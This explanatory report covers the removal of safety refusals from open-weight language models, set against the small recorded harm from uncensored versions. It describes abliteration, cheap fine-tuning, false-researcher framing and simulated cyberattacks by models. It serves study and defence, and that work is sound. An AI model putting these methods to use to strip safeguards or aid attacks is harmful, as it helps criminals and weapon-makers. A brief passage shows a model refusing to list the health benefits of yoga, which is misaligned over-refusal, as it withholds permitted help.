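# Removable safeguards in open-weight AI models and the small recorded harm from uncensored versions

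## The prediction, the outcome and the terms

An open-weight language model is an AI system whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run, alter and copy it. Developers usually train such models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023 several groups of researchers showed that anyone with the parameters could undo that training for less than $200, and they warned of what might follow. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported that this could be done in minutes of computing. Thousands of uncensored models, versions whose refusals somebody has deliberately removed, now circulate on public websites. Yet by the start of December 2026 nobody had publicly traced a catastrophe to one. This puzzle concerns models that produce text and code, not image generators.

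October 2026 brought so many serious computer intrusions that security specialists call it "Black October". The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms. Most had seen a sharp rise in breaches, and many of the firms saw increases of 30 to 100 per cent compared with October 2025 or the rest of 2026. On 29 October hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, far more than the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage in California's AI law.

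The largest cryptocurrency theft on record was an event of catastrophic size, and it happened when criminals were widely using AI tools, but nobody has publicly identified an uncensored model among the thieves' tools. Wilson reports in *What happened in Black October?* (2026) that many observers blame TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. He also writes that open-weight models without guardrails have opened hacking to unskilled people, but he sees no radical shift so far in the scale of the damage, which is an odd conclusion given the size of this theft. The day after the theft, Lambert questioned his own earlier view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He added that cryptocurrency firms have been hacked for so long that they are a poor gauge of new harm. Investigators have had little more than a month, and the attribution may change.

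### Weights, refusals and recall

Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A language model gains most of its abilities in a first, very long training run on a huge amount of text. After that run, it does not consistently refuse any kind of request. It learns to refuse in a later stage, called safety fine-tuning, which takes much less computation.

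Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes the stage in three steps. First, people wrote adversarial prompts with safe answers, and Meta trained the model to imitate the answers. Next, Meta trained a second model to score responses for safety and adjusted the language model towards responses with high scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Finally, Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of prompts, collected the more careful answers, and trained the model to give those answers without the instruction. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta hired more than 350 people for the first step alone.

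None of this reliably deletes what the model learned earlier. Gade and colleagues pointed to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, without changing its weights. If the right wording can produce a dangerous answer, the ability to give that answer must have survived the safety training. They inferred that more fine-tuning could reverse the effects of safety fine-tuning. A newer technique, abliteration, finds the pattern in the weights that the model uses to recognise harmful requests and cancels that pattern, without retraining the model on new examples.

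A company that keeps its model's weights private can also filter what users type and what the model returns, and it can see patterns of misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic discovered in 2026 that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. These controls don't stop all misuse, and WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report of May 2026, notes that people have used popular closed chatbots to plan mass violence. But a provider that finds a fault in a closed model can correct it for everyone who uses the model.

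Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer see prompts or ban accounts, and cannot recall the copies. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that release has no "undo" function. A developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it, and a user who wants the harmful answers has good reason to keep the old one.

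### Compliance, uplift, documented harm and catastrophe

Compliance means that a model answers a harmful request instead of refusing it, whether or not the answer is correct or useful. A model that invents a useless recipe for an explosive has fully complied. Much of the evidence on uncensored models measures only compliance. On one of their two sets of harmful prompts, Gade and colleagues counted refusals by searching the output for phrases such as "I cannot". The charity Tech Against Terrorism, which tested more than 130 models in 2026, says its benchmark score measures whether a model supplies the requested material, not whether anyone could use it to carry out an attack, as CBS News reports in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

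Uplift is how much further a person gets with the model than with the other sources they could have used, such as search engines, textbooks and accomplices. For an uncensored model, those sources also include ordinary chatbots, which can sometimes be jailbroken into giving the same answer. A model can therefore comply with every request and still provide no uplift.

Harm counts as documented if a public, checkable source attributes it at least partly to the use of an identified model or type of model. The Binance theft does not count as documented harm from uncensored models, although nobody doubts the loss. This definition will miss cases because people run open-weight models on their own machines, where no provider keeps a log.

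A catastrophe here means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. These figures come from SB 53, California's September 2025 statute on the most advanced AI models. Its text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. The statute counts intangible property, so a theft of digital currency can qualify. The threshold of 50 people is a convention, and an earlier draft set it at 100, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

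Only the scale of harm carries over from the statute, whose own term, "catastrophic risk", is much narrower. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
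- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute also leaves out information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, which comes close to requiring uplift. A bombing planned with the help of a small uncensored model would fall outside the legal definition even if it killed sixty people, which is enough deaths to meet the threshold for scale. The harm must also come from a "single event", so a million small frauds would not count as a catastrophe even if together they cost more than $1 billion.

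### Two claims from 2023

The warnings of 2023 contain two claims that readers have often treated as one: that people can cheaply remove refusals from published weights, and that serious harm will follow. The researchers who ran the experiments asserted the first without reservation but hedged on the second, though not all in the same way.

*unRLHF*, a post by Gade, Ladish and Lermen dated 12 October 2023, presented the cheap removal of safeguards as "a case against open-sourcing model weights". That conclusion depends on the second claim, because a safeguard that anyone can remove is a reason to withhold a model only if the model can do real damage without it.

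Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) established the first claim for the largest of Meta's Llama 2 models in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (LoRA is a low-cost method of fine-tuning). They wrote of "considerable uncertainty" about harm from the models of that time and saw greater danger in future ones. The lack of much recorded harm from Llama 2 and its contemporaries therefore does not refute them.

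They did borrow a dated forecast from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In July 2023 he told a United States Senate committee that extrapolating two to three years ahead suggested a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to supply the missing pieces of bioweapons production. The three years ended in July 2026. But Amodei's forecast was about what AI systems would be able to do, and the absence of an attack is only indirect evidence about that. In a 2024 revision of their paper, which cites studies of biological risk by RAND and OpenAI, Lermen and colleagues called the scope of misuse risks from current models "limited" but did not change their expectation about future models.

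Gade and colleagues went further, writing that Llama 2 was "likely already capable of being misused to cause harm at scale", with the severity and scope unknown. They meant phishing and other deception, harassment, persuasion and disinformation. These harms are spread across many victims and rarely amount to a single event, so the lack of a catastrophe is little evidence against the forecast. Records of fraud and abuse would test it better. Gade and colleagues also expected developers to keep releasing unrestricted versions of stronger models, and they were plainly right. They had already found several on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. CBS News reports that by late September 2026 the site held more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards.

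The most explicit argument from cheap fine-tuning to harm is that of Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*. They start from a formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the severity and prevalence of sources of harm, exposure is the extent to which people are subject to those sources, and vulnerability is how badly the sources can damage them. Chan and colleagues then consider how cheaper fine-tuning affects whether an attack seems worthwhile to the attacker. Their example is small groups that already want to carry out a chemical attack. AI does not change what these groups hope to gain. Cheaper fine-tuning may make an attack easier, because a model trained for the purpose can coach them, but it may also make an attack harder or riskier, because states can use the same techniques to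 watch or deter them. Chan and colleagues judge the first effect to be larger, so they expect more groups to find an attack worth attempting.

This fine-tuning includes teaching a model new dangerous skills as well as removing its refusals. Chan and colleagues put no numbers on any of the quantities, and they concede that their argument fits the next generation of models better, because the models of 2023 did not seem to help with chemical weapons. Their argument also covers only hazard. Under their formula, a large increase in hazard can produce little harm if exposure or vulnerability is low, which is consistent with the outcome so far.

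Seger and colleagues, a group of more than twenty authors, wrote about policy and ran no experiments. They assumed that malicious users can disable a released model's safeguards, and argued that developers might soon build models so capable that publishing the weights would do more harm than good. They defined extreme risks as risks of significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, and thought the models of 2023 were arguably not capable enough to pose the worst of these.

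Three of these four papers placed the worst danger in models that did not yet exist, and the fourth predicted that the danger would grow. The small recorded harm in 2023 and 2024 therefore does not refute them. This defense weakens each year, because the models they described have begun to appear. WXXI News, citing the International AI Safety Report, puts open-weight models less than a year behind the most advanced closed ones. Either the open models of 2026 still lack the dangerous abilities, or they have them and something else is limiting the harm.

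### The optimists' claim

In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar fully accept the first claim but argue that it matters little. They call model alignment, meaning training that shapes a model's behaviour, including its refusals, "pointless against adversaries who can write code or have even a small budget". A government can train its own model, and a scammer or a terrorist group can pay someone to fine-tune the refusals out of an open one. They argue that even a worldwide ban on new open models would do little to reduce fraud and disinformation, since the models already released are good enough for both. They conclude that refusals never held attackers back, and that defenders should protect the targets of attacks, such as social media platforms and software code.

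If that is right, safeguards can be easy to remove without much recorded harm, because removing a barrier that stopped no serious attacker should not produce a wave of serious attacks. Narayanan and colleagues still tell readers to prepare for a world with unaligned models, and not to rely on alignment against catastrophic risks unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. A later essay on the same website, *AI safety is not a model property*, makes an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

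The argument is weaker for amateurs. Narayanan and colleagues think refusals have some effect on casual wrongdoers, such as a teenage bully, because ordinary users lack the time and skill to set up an open model and alter it themselves. That was a fair description when they wrote it, but by May 2026, WXXI News reports, a program called Heretic could remove a model's refusals with two lines of instructions, and thousands of models with their refusals already removed could be downloaded. If refusals used to stop some of these people, the first sign that they no longer do should be a rise in small, clumsy harms, well before any catastrophe.

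## Experiments on removing a model's refusals

Researchers have now spent three years testing the first claim of 2023, that people can cheaply remove refusals from published weights. In October 2023 Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 on examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The largest was the most capable open-weight model at its release. The team rented one graphics processor (GPU) and generated the examples on a total budget of under $200. They put 783 harmful questions to the original 70-billion-parameter model and to the altered one. The original refused 744 (95 per cent), and the altered model refused five.

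Software that counts refusals by searching for stock phrases can miss some, so an annotator also read every response from the altered model. The model answered most questions about copyright, a subject missing from the training examples, which suggests that the training had weakened refusal in general. On a separate set of 520 harmful instructions, the original models still refused 35 to 55 per cent of the time when given a simple jailbreak, while the altered 7- and 70-billion-parameter models refused none with the same jailbreak.

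By July 2024, removing a model's refusals had become much cheaper. *Badllama 3*, by Dmitrii Volkov of the research group Palisade Research, describes doing this to Llama 3 on one GPU. With standard fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter version took five minutes and cost less than 50 cents, and the 70-billion-parameter version took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Newer methods cut these times to one minute and 30 minutes. Volkov also altered the smaller model in half an hour on a free cloud service. These costs exclude the training examples, which he reused from the Llama 2 experiments. The changes fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can add to their own copy of the model without repeating the work.

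The models in both experiments are long out of date, and by 2026 removing a model's refusals no longer required an expert. In May 2026 the Financial Times published a test it had run with Alice, an AI safety company. According to the law firm Akerman, a journalist used the program Heretic to remove the refusals of Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. The Russian-language news site The Insider gives the same time, and both accounts say the journalist had no specialist hardware.

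Akerman also says that the program needs only a standard laptop, which is doubtful for this model. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, and Lermen and colleagues estimated that a model of that size takes at least 35 gigabytes of GPU memory even when heavily compressed, which few laptops have. The test shows that a non-specialist can remove refusals quickly, but neither account gives a refusal rate, so it is unclear how completely they were removed.

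Alice had already published a separate test in April, described in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026). It used Heretic on six models and gave each 110 dangerous prompts. The altered models answered 96 to 100 per cent of them, including one model that had refused every prompt before the change and answered all of them afterwards. Models with stronger initial safety training were no more resistant than the others. Alice sells protection against misuse of AI, so it has an interest in alarming results, but its figures are close to those Lermen and colleagues obtained by another method.

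### Why removal is cheap

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change as the text passes through the model. Each list can represent a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that directions in this space often correspond to recognisable features of the text, such as its topic or language.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to refusal. They found it by taking the difference between the model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and tested it on 13 models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. When they erased the direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models began to refuse harmless ones. A Google model,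 for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results show that the direction controls refusal and does not merely accompany it.

Abliteration permanently erases this direction from the weights. It takes little compute because the behaviour that safety training produces is concentrated enough for a short calculation to find.

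Arditi and colleagues found that the edited Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to only 4 to 23 per cent of requests when Meta's default safety instruction preceded each prompt, compared with 61 to 80 per cent without it. Edited versions of the Chinese Qwen models gave harmful answers to about three-quarters or more of requests either way. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can leave the instruction out, so the higher figures for Llama 2 are the relevant ones.

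Jailbreaks had already suggested that a model's knowledge survives safety training, and studies of models' internal activity support this. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites an analysis which found that a common method of safety training taught a model to bypass its ability to produce toxic text without removing that ability. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for recognising harm and another for refusing. Under some jailbreaks, a model's activations still mark a request as harmful while the model answers it. Abliteration therefore probably breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing, and leaves much of the recognition intact.

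Later work found multiple refusal directions rather than one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacked an ability, or because the request was too vague. The directions differed between categories, yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. Erasing a direction, however, left other components of refusal in place. Wollschläger and colleagues, whose work *Minionese* also describes, found families of directions that can each control refusal.

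If refusal has several components, a model may still refuse some requests after an edit removes one of them. This makes removing refusals more work for some models, but they still contain the knowledge they refuse to share, and someone who fails with one edit can try another.

### Larger and newer models

In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) used abliteration to remove some refusals from Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, about 14 times as many as the largest model that Arditi and colleagues tested. Their employer, Cracken AI, wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking while still refusing other harmful requests. Refusals about cybersecurity fell from 100 to 7 per cent on prompts that the three wrote themselves, but refusals about cybercrime fell only from 88 to 51 per cent on prompts from standard benchmarks. The benchmark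 figure better indicates how the edit performs on requests its makers did not anticipate.

The remaining refusals were partly intentional. On the benchmark prompts, Kimi K2 still refused 88 per cent of requests about chemical and biological weapons and other hazards, down from 100 per cent. Other people have tried to remove all refusals. Hadetskyi and colleagues note that publicly available uncensored versions of Kimi K2 refuse between 0 and 20 per cent of requests across all subjects.

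They also applied one fixed recipe to 24 models from ten developers, and the results varied widely. On average, refusals of cybercrime requests fell by only 15.5 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama Maverick lost refusals on every subject, while the edit had no effect on Mistral Large and GLM 4.7. A model's architecture and type of safety training helped predict the outcome, but its size did not. These results understate what people can do when they adapt the method to one model.

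The whole study took about 600 GPU-hours on servers with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, rented from Google. That averages 25 GPU-hours per model, which is affordable for a small company, though well beyond what a laptop can do.

Other researchers have had less success with very large models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that its team could not produce a good abliterated version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The method also failed on a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, calls abliteration uncertain at the scale of the most advanced models and warns that it can degrade them. One team's failure is weak evidence that a model is secure, especially since others have made uncensored versions of Kimi K2, a larger model.

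Developers might also have made newer models harder to alter. The developer of a recent removal method says that erasing directions increasingly fails on newer models. Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. He used the same limited search effort on every model, then tested each altered model with 972 harmful prompts.

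After edits that erase directions, the newer model in a pair refused from 1 percentage point less to 37 points more than the older one. With the recent method, which adjusts the weights without identifying a direction, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. The increase clearly exceeded the variation between runs only in the OLMo family after edits that erase directions. In Google's Gemma family, the apparent increase came from a collection of prompts about malicious code and reversed on public test sets.

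These results do not show a general trend towards stronger refusals. They also measure only the refusals that remain after a fixed amount of effort to remove them, and an attacker with more time might remove more.

### Answering and answering well

Akerman writes that an abliterated model "retains its full capabilities", which is nearly true on standard tests. Lermen and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.62 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, before fine-tuning and 0.63 after. Of the 24 models that Hadetskyi and colleagues edited, DeepSeek-V3 lost the most, at 0.028, and no other model's score changed by more than 0.006. *Badllama 3* also reports minimal losses on exam-style tests.

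These exams show that the edit has not damaged the model in general, but because their questions are harmless, they can't show whether its answers to harmful requests are correct. Volkov judged his own model's harmful answers to be reasonably good "to the naked eye" and left proper measurement to a later paper.

Young cites an experiment that measured compliance and skill separately. An edit raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Removing refusals gives users access to whatever ability a model already has, which may be limited.

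Even the refusal counts are approximate. Hadetskyi and colleagues counted refusals using 31 phrase-matching rules. Young cites a comparison in which phrase matching agreed only weakly with human judgements, scoring 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Language models trained for the task scored about 0.81. In Young's own experiment, phrase counts matched an automatic judge's counts when averaged across models, but for individual models the two differed by an average of 7 percentage points. An error of that size could explain some of the smaller differences between models, but not a fall from 95 per cent to under 1 per cent.

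Abliteration can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared the original and abliterated versions of two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Qwen. Each version predicted whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks, and repeated every prediction five times. The four versions made 21,600 predictions in total. The original models never refused this task, so any difference between versions had to be a side effect.

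The abliterated models were more optimistic. The Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original, and the Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they had to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence fell slightly for Gemma and rose clearly for Qwen. None of the four versions showed skill at picking stocks. The abliterated versions followed instructions almost as well as the originals.

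Fafuła is an independent researcher and the paper is a draft. Both abliterated models came from the same maker, so other ways of removing refusals may have different side effects. He discarded one set of results because an uncensored model came with an outdated file that garbled its instructions. People who download such models may run into similar faults without noticing them.

Weakening a model's refusals can also have beneficial side effects. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measured how well five models detected a concept that researchers had inserted into their activations. Weakening the refusal direction improved detection in all five, after allowing for false alarms. The largest gain for each model ranged from 14.6 to 58.2 percentage points, while erasing a random direction mostly brought no improvement.

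A model with any of these side effects could still be used to cause harm. Amateurs may be affected most when a model expresses less doubt, because they can't check its answers themselves and so depend on its warnings.

### Defences that protect refusals

Young reviews several attempts to make refusals harder to remove. One method erases the refusal direction during training so that the model learns to refuse without it. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this cut the success rate of attacks from 53 to 10 per cent. Another method trains models to give longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal over more of the text. Abliteration then reduced refusals by at most 10 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in ordinary models. A third method leaves the refusals removable but trains the model to give false answers to most hazardous requests once they are gone. That could make an uncensored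 model less useful even though it complies with everything.

Young also warns that researchers easily overstate how durable a defence is, because small changes to an attack can reverse the result. Tamper-resistant training, which was designed mainly to withstand fine-tuning, is an example. One version simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training, so that the model learns to keep refusing afterwards. Another arranges the weights so that training the model towards harmful answers also damages its general abilities. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simple attacks without fine-tuning raised the success rate against models with these defences from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent.

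### Filtering the training data

Tamper-resistant training is meant to preserve a model's refusals. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and can provide little of it even after its refusals are removed.

The 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance* reports the main test. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats. The models had much less knowledge of the subject and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with earlier defences, which developers had added after the main training run.

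But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a person who already has the right documents, or who connects the model to a search tool, can restore some of what the filter removed. The result also comes from small models and one field, so it does not show that filtering would withstand a much larger retraining effort, or that it would work as well in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, which may be better at reconstructing missing facts from related ones.

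Cybersecurity is a harder case for data filtering than biology is. Lermen and colleagues pointed out that filtering does not address knowledge with both good and bad uses, and a model that can find software flaws to repair can also find flaws to attack. Filtering also has to happen before the main training run, so it does not affect models already released.

Filtering may also help protect refusals. Hadetskyi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which models that learned safety only through refusals were the easiest to abliterate, while combining refusal training with safer data gave partial protection. Young describes a similar result for a single model with 1.7 billion parameters, which resisted abliteration best when its main training run included a full set of safety measures. Partial protection in such small models is encouraging, but it is far from a defence that developers of large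 models could rely on.

### Verdict on the first claim

Researchers in 2023 were right that a model's refusals can be removed. The evidence is strong for models of up to about 70 billion parameters, because several groups have used different methods to remove most or nearly all refusals from different families of models at little cost. It is weaker for the largest models, where some attempts have failed and the work needs rented servers. But not every attempt has to succeed, because once one person shares a good uncensored version, everyone else can use it without repeating the work.

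Uncensored versions also now appear sooner after a model's release. *Badllama 3* notes that in 2024 a good uncensored version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 appeared after 20 days. In 2026 Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the creator of Heretic, told the Financial Times that he had removed the refusals of Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. That is his own account, but Google did not dispute the general point; according to Akerman, it called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models". A developer that publishes a model's weights today should assume that a version without refusals will follow within days, and should judge the release by what that version could do.

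## Tests of dangerous ability once refusals are gone

A model that answers every harmful request is dangerous only if its answers are correct and someone can act on them. Researchers can check the answers automatically, with exam questions or simulated attacks, which is quick and fairly cheap. To test whether people can act on the answers, they need a trial in which only some participants have the model. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the best-known ones used models from 2023 to 2025.

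### Knowledge and model size

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in July 2025, starts from a practical problem. The ideal test would put realistic dangerous questions to a model and compare its answers with those of experts. The FAR.AI team knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself help an attacker. They therefore measured a model's willingness and its knowledge separately, and multiplied the two:

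effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

To measure compliance, they had a language model write 1,111 harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and used another model to judge whether each answer complied. To measure accuracy, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless, but they test knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. The team recorded which of the four options the model rated most probable and ignored what it wrote, so the test could measure knowledge even in a model inclined to refuse.

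Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 per cent for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to about 85 per cent for one with 405 billion. Removing refusals hardly changed these scores but greatly increased compliance. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones answered up to 95 per cent. The combined score therefore stayed below 0.05 for most of the originals, whatever their size, but rose with size once the refusals were gone. Qwen 2.5 models followed the same pattern.

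Larger models know more but also refuse more reliably, and these two trends cancel out until somebody removes the refusals. A developer that tests only the safeguarded version of an open-weight model will therefore miss most of the risk. The FAR.AI team found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for dangerous abilities after removing the safeguards.

The combined score is a poor guide to how much harm a model could do. A model that complied with 95 per cent of requests and picked its answers at random would still score about 0.24, because one guess in four would be right. Recognising the correct option is also much easier than writing a procedure that works. The team acknowledge that their measure will be too high if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones. They also tested only two families of models. The result is best read as a comparison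 showing that removing refusals exposes more knowledge in a large model than in a small one.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could by removing its refusals and teaching it new skills. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text.

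The altered model still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards before the release of a model that reaches "High". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach that level. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological ability available in open models, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

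OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in a reassuring result. But it attacked the model with training systems and expertise that few outsiders have. Someone who only removed the refusals in 2025 would probably have ended up with a weaker model than OpenAI's. The tests are therefore fairly good evidence that gpt-oss could not give enough help by OpenAI's standard, which would by itself explain the lack of catastrophes from it.

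The comparison with other open models is a weaker argument for release. If every developer asks only whether its model adds much to what is already public, many small increases in dangerous ability can add up to a large one that no developer has had to justify.

### Comparing answers with a web search

Neither FAR.AI nor OpenAI measured what an attacker could have found without a model. Tech Against Terrorism tried to in a pilot published in July 2026. It tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, on 26 kinds of terrorist misuse and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The user stated a wish to cause harm in one version of each request, gave no reason in another, and claimed to be a researcher in the third.

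For comparison, software ran equivalent web searches for each prompt and gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time. Tech Against Terrorism then graded how much the model's answer added to the search results. About a third of the answers gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what the search had found. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources, and nine gave instructions that the organisation judged accurate and usable.

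Two of the 27 models were uncensored versions that outsiders had made from open-weight models, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. These rates do not measure how many of their answers were better than a search. Most of the answers came from the other 25 models, which still had their safeguards, so the headline figure of a third mainly reflects how weak ordinary safeguards are.

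In the pilot, models fully refused only 57 per cent of requests. In another 15 per cent of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. Changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent, with no change to the technical content. A would-be attacker who is willing to lie can therefore already get some of what an uncensored model offers, which reduces the advantage of having one.

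Tech Against Terrorism describes its figures as lower bounds because it sent each prompt once, with no follow-up questions or jailbreaks. That is reasonable for compliance, since a persistent user would get more answers. It is less convincing for uplift, which depends on how good the automated search was. A determined person might search for longer, read specialist books or ask an accomplice, and any of these would shrink the model's advantage. The counts of 15 and nine models also include any model with a single qualifying answer, out of about 90 per model on average. Most importantly, nobody tried to use the answers.

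### Cyberattacks on simulated networks

Testers can simulate real harm more closely in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model can carry out an attack itself on a simulated network. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 this way in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish the model's weights. The results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

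The main test was a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take over the network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American closed models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

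UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gives it initial access and tells it to. The simulated network is easier to attack than a real company's. It has no defenders or security software, setting off an alarm has no consequences for the attacker, and its designers made sure a route to the end exists.

A second test gave the models 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3, the most capable open model in July 2026, could do the early work on such an attack but did not achieve arbitrary code execution for any of the flaws. The best closed models achieved it for 20 on average.

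Nobody had to remove Kimi K3's refusals for these tests, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The gap between 17 and 28.5 steps is therefore a difference in what the models can do. An ordinary criminal would get less help from the closed models than the institutes did, because the public versions have those safeguards on.

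A stronger open model, GLM-5.3, followed within weeks. The Chinese company Z.ai released it in August 2026, and Anthropic published its own tests in September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks on the Chrome engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model whose release Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. These figures can't be compared directly with those for Kimi K3, because the two groups of testers used different set-ups. Still, GLM-5.3 completed the step that Kimi K3 had failed every time.

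Anthropic also removed GLM-5.3's refusals and then measured its abilities. This is the most direct evidence of what an uncensored version of a leading open model can do. The Japanese technology site ITmedia gives the details in *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. Abliteration took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost about $4,400, which is more than 20 times what Lermen and colleagues spent on Llama 2, but a criminal group could easily afford it. The altered model refused about 2, 3 and 12 per cent of requests on three standard sets of harmful prompts. It did as well as the original on science tests, and its scores on some of the cybersecurity tests fell by only a few per cent.

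Most attackers would not need to spend the money. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. ITmedia explains that the 100 per cent figure is for the abliterated version; the lower figures are for prompting tricks that do not change the weights. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

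Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so outside confirmation matters. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* offers some, describing a separate assessment by the security research firm Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

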